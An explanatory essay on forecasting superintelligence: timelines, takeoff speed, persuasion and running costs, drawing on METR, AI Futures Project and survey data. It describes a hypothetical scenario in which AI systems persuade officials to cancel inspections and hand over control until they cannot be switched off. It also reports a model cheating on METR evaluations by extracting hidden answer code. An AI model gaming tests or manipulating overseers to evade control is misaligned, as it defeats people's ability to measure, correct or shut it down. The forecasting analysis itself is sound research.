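# Forecasting superintelligence: timelines, takeoff speed, persuasion, running costs and their joint plausibility

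## The four assumptions and the basic terms

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Mathematicians and engineers have speculated about its arrival since the 1960s, and in recent years forecasting it has become a small field with its own models, surveys and quarterly updates. The forecasts matter for planning because laws, power stations and safety research programmes take years to put in place.

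People who argue about what superintelligence would do to the world often assume four things together: that it will arrive soon, that AI will improve very fast once it gets close to superintelligence, that superintelligence will persuade people better than any human can, and that it will be cheap enough to run in large numbers. These are separate claims, so a forecaster can be right about the date and wrong about the rest. Evidence about the date comes from trends in AI capability, about speed from growth economics, about persuasion from experiments on people's opinions, and about cost from the price of chips and electricity.

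### A story that needs all four

Suppose that in 2028 an AI company hands its research over to its own AI systems. Within six months the systems go from matching the company's best researchers to far surpassing everyone alive, and neither the government nor any rival has anything comparable. The company runs a million copies on chips it already owns. Some of the copies talk every day with directors, regulators, journalists and customers, and change their minds. The board cancels a planned inspection, and a ministry hands over control of its payment systems. By 2030 nobody can switch the AI systems off.

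If the same scenario happens in 2060 instead, legislators have three more decades to write inspection laws, and researchers have as long to learn how to control such systems. It may still end badly, but the case for emergency measures today is much weaker.

If the 2028 date holds but takeoff lasts fifteen years instead of six months, rivals catch up and regulators can see weaker systems misbehave first. Society would also have time to prepare. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a jump from human-level to superintelligent AI within months or a few years would by default leave no time for this.

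If only the persuasion assumption fails, and the systems argue about as well as a good lawyer, the board hears them out and holds the inspection anyway. The systems would then need another route to power, and one may exist. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, of the research group METR, who expects that systems emerging from such a feedback loop could very quickly develop new weapons. That scenario needs different evidence.

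If instead one copy costs as much per hour as a hundred engineers, the company runs a few thousand copies, uses nearly all of them for research and has none to spare for talking to the public.

### Training, running and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, a computer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly. This usually takes weeks or months. Running the model, or inference, means using the trained weights to do work. A company pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge by the token.

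The computation used in both activities is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy mentions a past training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Davidson's median guess was that training artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, would take 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020.

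Taken as a count of raw arithmetic, that gap of more than eleven powers of ten looks hopeless. But better algorithms get more out of each operation, and one FLOP with 2025 software might do the work of ten with 2020 software, in Davidson's illustration. Forecasters therefore track effective compute, which for the largest training run is a product of three things:

Effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

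If in one year a company doubles its spending, buys chips that give 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar and makes its software three times as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 3, or 8.4. Cheap software progress can therefore substitute for expensive hardware, which is why much of the argument about fast improvement concerns software.

Running cost is a separate assumption from capability. Davidson distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that can "readily automate" it, which also requires enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who now does the task. A capable system can also be poor value. The Decoder describes a METR test, based on a contest to speed up an AI training run, in which six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend. Human experts cost about $2,500 for each one per cent of improvement. People became better value than the AI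 once spending passed a threshold between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers or engineers work with AI than without it. It is easy to confuse with the speed-up of overall progress. Suppose a ten-month project is half human work and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the human work ten times faster, the project takes five and a half months, so a labour uplift of 10 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

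Employees at the AI company Anthropic who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, while the company's benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Researchers disagree about how much a given productivity uplift speeds up overall progress. A July 2026 note from METR (2026) guesses that progress doubles in pace when researcher uplift reaches about 3.5. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects that estimate and argues that an uplift of 40 would far more than double the pace. If the METR guess is anywhere near right,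 a true twelvefold uplift across the company should have produced more than a doubling. Perhaps the employees overrate their gains, or too few of them had the best model for long enough.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Forecasters need to state the milestone because people use "timeline" for very different events. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several, including the date when some capability exists, the date of a visible effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

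Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from one stated level to a higher one. Suppose one forecaster, Anna, expects full automation of AI research in 2028 and superintelligence in 2040, while another, Ben, expects them in 2035 and 2036. Anna has the shorter timeline to automated research, but Ben expects a faster takeoff and an earlier arrival of superintelligence. If they debated only whether timelines are "short", they could miss these differences, because the word doesn't specify which milestone they mean.

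An estimate of takeoff speed is misleading unless it states both its start and end points. Davidson's median estimate is three years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson's best guess for the later period from AGI to superintelligence is less than one year.

### Median, mode and conditional forecasts

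Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of superintelligence.

| Period | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, 2027. The median is the date by which the running total reaches 50%, halfway through 2030. This forecaster can consistently say both "2027 is the most likely year" and "it probably won't happen before 2030". The forecast has no average date because the last row includes "never".

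Real forecasts are skewed the same way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding at a leading company by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance only by October 2070. His 50% date is about two and a half years after his 10% date but about four decades before his 90% date.

Newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast, its most likely year, with the median. The three belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the 2025 scenario AI 2027, whose title names what was then a most likely year. When the group released a new model, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared that old mode with the new model's median-type output and reported a large delay. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports a smaller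 one: Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing given that another is true, so the same underlying beliefs can produce different medians under different conditions. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2028, the first two rows of the table drop out, the remaining 65% is rescaled to 100%, and the median moves to early 2035. If the condition is instead that it arrives by the end of 2050, the median moves earlier, to the autumn of 2029.

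Published figures very often depend on such a condition, which people tend to leave out when quoting them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, assuming that AGI comes before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and the date with even odds falls somewhere in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because medians of many people's answers do not multiply exactly. The AI Futures Project's August dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects governments or companies to slow development should expect later dates.

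### From Good's explosion to quantitative models

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the basic argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth).

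The date was wrong. The argument was also incomplete, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* took up that problem and treated the explosion as a question of returns, meaning how much further improvement a system gets by reinvesting its intelligence in making itself smarter.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave takeoff its standard vocabulary. A slow takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, reproduces Bostrom's equation:

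Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While humans do all the work, optimization power grows slowly. Once the system works on itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence. Suppose the two grow in proportion. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter, each doubling takes less time than the last. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no intelligence explosion. The equation doesn't determine which case holds, and Bostrom offered no measured values for either quantity.

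AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces numerical forecasts of AGI's arrival to Hans Moravec. In 1988 he compared the operations per second of computers and the human brain and predicted AGI for 2010, then in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000, and each arrived at the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing power needed to train a brain-like system, allowed for better algorithms, and reached a median of 2050. Davidson added the feedback that Good had described by modelling how AI that automates part of the research speeds up the rest.

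The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model starts from trends in what AI can do. It then models the automation of coding, followed by the automation of research judgement (deciding which experiments to run and what to learn from them), and finally self-improvement without human involvement. Only some of its parameters rest on data, and the group describes the others as intuitive guesses. None of this modelling covers everything in the 2028 story. Davidson says the takeoff framework cannot predict when AI becomes superhuman at persuasion, so that forecast needs another source.

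### Who makes the forecasts now

The AI Futures Project probably has the shortest current timelines of any research group. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving at about twice the historical rate, mostly because AI was helping to develop it. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

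Forecasting panels give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, and their median forecast of 2050 is more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's dates. Part of the gap comes from how the panel defines AGI. It must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report. A good deal of disagreement surely remains after adjusting for the definition and the timing.

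OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. At the time of writing, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. AI companies have data that outsiders lack, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

Naam, an independent critic, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google but little if any Anthropic data, because detailed figures from that company were lacking. METR's report covers only Anthropic. The most alarming and most deflating evidence therefore describe different companies, and both could be accurate. Zvi takes a position in between,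 putting the chance of automated AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### The order of work

Anyone judging the 2028 story as a whole first has to define its parts clearly enough that two people who disagree would later agree on who was right. For example, "soon" could be defined as reaching a named milestone before a named date, and "persuasive" as having a measured effect on particular people in a particular setting.

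The forecaster next makes a separate forecast for each part, states the conditions that forecast depends on, and then combines the four. The chance that all four parts hold cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, and it may be far lower, depending on how strongly the parts are correlated.

Last, the forecaster writes down what the forecast implies for the coming months and compares that with what happens. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model-based distribution gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. The group calculated from METR's report that the factor had reached about 1.7, and it revised its dates within the week.

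## Defining each assumption so that it can be checked

To make a claim about superintelligence checkable, a forecaster needs a threshold, a date and a test. The AI Futures Project could tell in November that its August forecast had missed, because the forecast specified a quantity, a number and a month. Nothing that happens next year can count against the claim that "superintelligence is coming soon", because it includes no such details.

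The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks on METR's benchmark that take a human expert eight hours or more. This is a good question because anyone will be able to look up the answer, provided METR is still measuring. Longer tasks cost more to build and to time people on, so a question about 2030 should name a fallback test in case METR has stopped.

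A definition should also say which version of the test counts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would reach 14% accuracy on the hard questions of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. But the platform keeps changing its questions, and a model may score lower on a later set. The experts' forecast was therefore years too slow if the 2025 problems count, but it may still be right if only a later set does.

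A more precise definition can also change the forecast date. Prediction platforms have to define artificial general intelligence by criteria that can be verified, and narrower criteria are easier to meet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. Similarly, the 6% probability that Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" applies to a definition that Redwood wrote itself.

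### Four milestones

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. The table compares three of them with superintelligence.

| Milestone | Work covered | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Coding at a leading AI company | Be worth more to the company than all its human software engineers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI research | Be worth more than a team of the world's best researchers working without AI |
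| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all tasks | Beat top human experts |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Beat the best humans by a wide margin |

The definitions of AC and SAR both compare AI working alone with humans working alone. A mixed team might beat either, so human engineers could still be useful when an AC arrives. The comparison is also hypothetical, since no company will have to choose between all its engineers and all its AI. An outsider would therefore need a proxy, such as the verdict of a panel with access to the company's records.

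To count as TED-AI under the project's definition, a system placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half the country's AI computing power. The project's superintelligence must lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional. This makes "much better" precise, but checking it requires a scale that measures both gaps, and most jobs have no such scale.

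The forecast depends on the milestone, even when the forecasters and evidence stay the same. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR would likely arrive in 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

A forecast also needs to specify which stage its date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. In American factories, productivity gains came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. AI may spread much faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly. Still, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because their dates refer to different stages.

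### Tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey

Even a careful definition can produce strange answers. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another concerned "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%, with results from two earlier surveys:

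| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates for tasks and occupations differ, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption should make the date for tasks earlier, but probably not by seven decades. The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among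 the last automated. Thinking about that occupation first may have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay. But both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," which some respondents may have ignored.

The later date looks like an outlier. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating from that progress gave a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks than to the 93 years from the direct question about occupations.

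A second wording effect appeared throughout the survey. Half the participants gave the probability of reaching a milestone by fixed years, and the other half gave the years by which that probability would reach fixed levels. For HLMI, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. The survey is too old to show what researchers expect now, but it still shows why it matters to check the exact question behind a survey median.

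Readers can't tell from the abbreviation HLMI which definition a forecast uses. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This AI doesn't have to do physical work or be cheap. The survey participants' median forecast for its arrival was 2030.

### Measuring takeoff

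The most direct measure of takeoff speed is the time between two milestones, and both must be dated precisely enough to test the claim. If experts can only say that SAR arrived sometime between March and September, they can't settle whether superintelligence followed within six months.

Another measure is how many years' worth of past progress AI companies make in one year. Progress can be measured with an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the index was growing by 15 points a year, so three years of progress in one would be a rise of 45 points. The claim also has to state its baseline. If progress in 2026 is already twice as fast as the historical rate, as METR estimates for Anthropic, then "three years in one" could mean three years of progress at the historical rate,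 or three at the 2026 rate, which equals six at the historical rate. Readers can check this measure without deciding when superintelligence arrived, but they can't use it to show that superintelligence has arrived.

Economists prefer to look at growth. Transformative AI means AI with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution, and forecasters often define it as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. World output grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in under three. Governments already publish growth figures, but these could come far too late. In the 2028 story, people lose control by 2030, possibly before growth has changed much.

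The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues could be cited for or against a fast takeoff, depending on the measure used. Participants read an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median participant gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median chance given to AI being vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was only 10%.

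### Opinion, behaviour and power

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, sorts persuasive ability into four rough tiers. The first is the median human, and the second is the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales. The third is the human peak, with examples including Henry Kissinger at diplomacy and Bill Clinton at in-person political conversation. The fourth is superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than the human peak in several important dimensions. Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the first and second tiers.

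That guess covers many abilities, including deception, building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies. Nobody is at the human peak in all of them. Clinton's talent in person is weak evidence that he could found a religion, and an AI could be superhuman in private chats but mediocre on television. The tiers are useful for describing a general impression, but a checkable claim has to specify a setting and a human opponent.

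It also has to pick an outcome:

- A change of opinion is a change in what people say they believe, for example on a questionnaire after a conversation.
- A change of behaviour is something they do, such as giving money, voting or signing a contract.
- A gain in power is something the persuader can do afterwards that it couldn't do before, such as running a ministry's payment systems.

People may report a new opinion and act as before, and thousands of people may act without giving the persuader any lasting control. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, 2026) measured behaviour through real donations, and the AI beat professional canvassers, though Linch points out that the donations were fractions of a pound.

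Whether an AI is more persuasive than humans can also depend on the rules of the contest. In another of Hackenburg's experiments, elite debaters were as persuasive as the AI after they had been coached and the AI had to keep its messages as short as theirs. A definition of superhuman persuasion should therefore specify whether the AI may write more than a human could in the same time. For the 2028 story it should be allowed to, since nobody would be limiting the length of its messages.

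### Units of running cost

AI companies quote prices per token, so cost per token is the easiest figure to find. It is a poor basis for comparing AI with people because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. Consider two hypothetical models working on a task that takes a human expert four hours. Model A uses 2 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Model B uses 15 million and succeeds 50% of the time.

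| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Cost per attempt | $20 | $30 |
| Cost per completed task | $25 | $60 |
| Cost per expert-hour of completed work | $6.25 | $15 |

Model B's finished work costs more than twice as much as Model A's, even though its tokens cost a fifth as much. These costs exclude checking the work. If checking whether each attempt succeeded takes $50 of someone's time, the cost per expert-hour rises to about $22 for Model A and $40 for Model B, and most of the cost for either model is human labour.

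Cost per expert-hour is the best unit for comparing AI with an employee, and it also makes short and long tasks comparable. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Ord complains that charts of AI's growing time horizon leave out cost. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at half the tasks that take people two hours, so Ord would divide the model's cost for such a task by two. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting hourly rate has been rising.

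The hourly cost of running a copy doesn't determine how many copies can run. A company with chips for ten thousand copies can't run a million this year, however cheap each one is.

### Overlapping claims and hidden conditions

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2030, and a 25% chance that AI goes from SAR to superintelligence in under a year, by the end of 2030. The chance of both is 25%, because the second claim already includes the first. Multiplying the two would wrongly give 10%. The forecaster can avoid this error by estimating how likely a fast takeoff is if superintelligence arrives by the end of 2030. Here that probability is 62.5%, and multiplying it by 40% gives the correct 25%. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute used this conditional form in a pilot survey, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted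 how much progress would accelerate under several hypotheticals.

The assumed arrival date can also limit how slow takeoff could be. Nobody has a SAR yet, so if one has to come first and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2028, the step between them can take at most about two years, which is a fairly fast takeoff.

An arrival claim can also include an assumption about cost. The 2023 survey's definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, so a forecaster who multiplies the probability of HLMI by a separate probability that AI will be cheap counts part of the cost assumption twice.

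A forecast may also depend on an unstated condition. Before August, the AI Futures Project didn't make clear whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. Suppose the chance of SAR by a given date is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A reader who mistook the 60% for the overall chance would think SAR likely by that date, when the forecaster thinks it slightly unlikely.

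### One loose claim rewritten

A forecast might claim that superintelligence is coming soon, will take off fast, will be able to talk anyone into anything, and will be cheap enough to run everywhere. One way to make these four claims checkable is to have them all assume that no government order or agreement between leading companies halts large training runs for six months or more before the end of 2030.

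1. By 31 December 2030 an AI system passes a test covering 50 kinds of remote work, set by a panel named in advance. In at least 45 of them, judges who don't know whose work they are reading prefer the AI's work to a leading specialist's at least as often as they prefer the specialist's to a median professional's.
2. If claim 1 comes true, the system passes no more than twelve months after the date on which, in the panel's judgement, its developer first had a SAR.
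3. If claims 1 and 2 come true, the system then holds one-hour text conversations with randomly chosen adults, within six months of passing and with no limit on the length of its messages. At least twice as many of them give £50 of their own money to a named charity as do so after talking to the most successful of 20 top fundraisers.
4. If the first three come true, then within a year of passing, the system does expert work at a computing cost below $20 per expert-hour, counting failed attempts, and its developer has enough chips to run a million copies at once.

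Forecasters who prefer other numbers can change one without rewriting the rest. Claim 3 is the weakest match for the original assumption, because it covers behaviour with modest stakes, while the 2028 story depends on directors and ministers handing over power. Researchers could hardly test that in a real ministry, so forecasters have to judge separately how well skill at raising £50 donations predicts the ability to persuade officials to give up power.

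## Forecasting the date from trends in capability

The arrival date is the part of the 2028 story with the most data behind it, because AI companies release new models every few months and testers have scored models going back to 2019. To turn those scores into a date, a forecaster picks a measure, fits a trend to it, decides what level marks the milestone and extends the trend until it reaches that level. The last step is to widen the answer to allow for mistakes in the others. For a measure that doubles at regular intervals, the sum is short:

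Months to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ current level)

Forecasters disagree mostly about the required level, and about whether the measure has much to do with the milestone.

### How METR measures time horizons

Most trend forecasts start from an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to estimate it. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% horizon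 is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length, which gives GPT-5 a 20% chance of completing a task of twelve and a half hours. The percentages are averages over very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

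*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the length of tasks, in human working time, that successive models could complete: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR then ran short of hard tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published results from a suite with much longer ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

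METR has published several doubling times, which differ by period and by task suite:

| Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | About 7 months |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 129 days (4.2 months) |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 suite | 3.6 months |

The seven-month and 89-day figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 129-day figure from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) and the newest from Faisal. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised tasks, put the recent pace at 3.5 months but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had been rapidly raising the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and the analysis argued that this share could not keep rising for long. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

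### From a horizon to a date

If the milestone requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the horizon must grow 167-fold from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or about 7.4 doublings. That would take 30 months if the horizon doubles every four months, putting the milestone in the summer of 2028, and 52 months if it doubles every seven, putting it in the summer of 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, also gives the summer of 2028.

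Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right requirement. Other choices give quite different answers:

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |
| 6,000 hours (three years) | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 10.7 | 43 months | 75 months |

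Requiring a short time horizon for an Automated Coder (AC) makes sense if AI agents can split a year-long project into month-long pieces, and requiring a long one makes sense if the difficulty is in making the pieces work together. Lifland and colleagues concede that it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC.

The choice has moved published forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after he cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one and shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. On a plain exponential, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about seven months, and no new measurement made that change necessary.

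The required success rate matters as much. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success on tasks of the same length delays the forecast date by about 2.5 doublings, or ten months at the four-month pace. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so the delay stays about the same as models improve.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and wants figures for 95% and 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. GPT-5's curve, if it holds that far out, would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, eight doublings below the 50% figure, so requiring 99% would delay the forecast date by nearly three years. But a company doesn't always need 99%, because an agent that fails half the time can try again where automatic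 tests easily catch bad code.

### How far to widen the range

Lee points out that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for setting an upper limit. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months at the four-month pace. Metavert also gives an interval for the doubling time, 104 to 158 days, which puts the 2,000-hour milestone 25 to 38 months after the 12-hour starting point.

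Some errors that sound serious have comparatively little effect on the forecast date. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, which delays a milestone by little more than a month.

Cheating is harder to dismiss. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) warned that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Metavert cites a METR finding that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

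The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its revised suite, and estimated the times for the rest. Most human times in the November suite are estimates as well. If METR overestimates how long those tasks take people, it overestimates the horizon by the same factor.

A subtler problem is that the scale itself is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and o1. Above 30 minutes the relationship is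 close to the straight line that METR assumes, so the objection applies less to recent doublings.

A test that runs out of hard tasks can understate progress as easily as overstate it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra abandoned, within weeks, a trend forecast that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. Agents had already written a browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. METR's comparison of human and agent costs for speeding up an AI training run has no upper limit, because agents can keep improving a result after they pass any given mark. The comparison is still rough, because METR based the human side on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

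Forecasters also allow for mistakes they can't identify. In August, Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. His adjusted forecast gave a 10% chance of AC by January 2027, 50% by January 2029 and 90% by January 2050. Kokotajlo used the same model with different parameters and made smaller adjustments, and his forecast reached 90% by April 2030.

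### Has progress accelerated?

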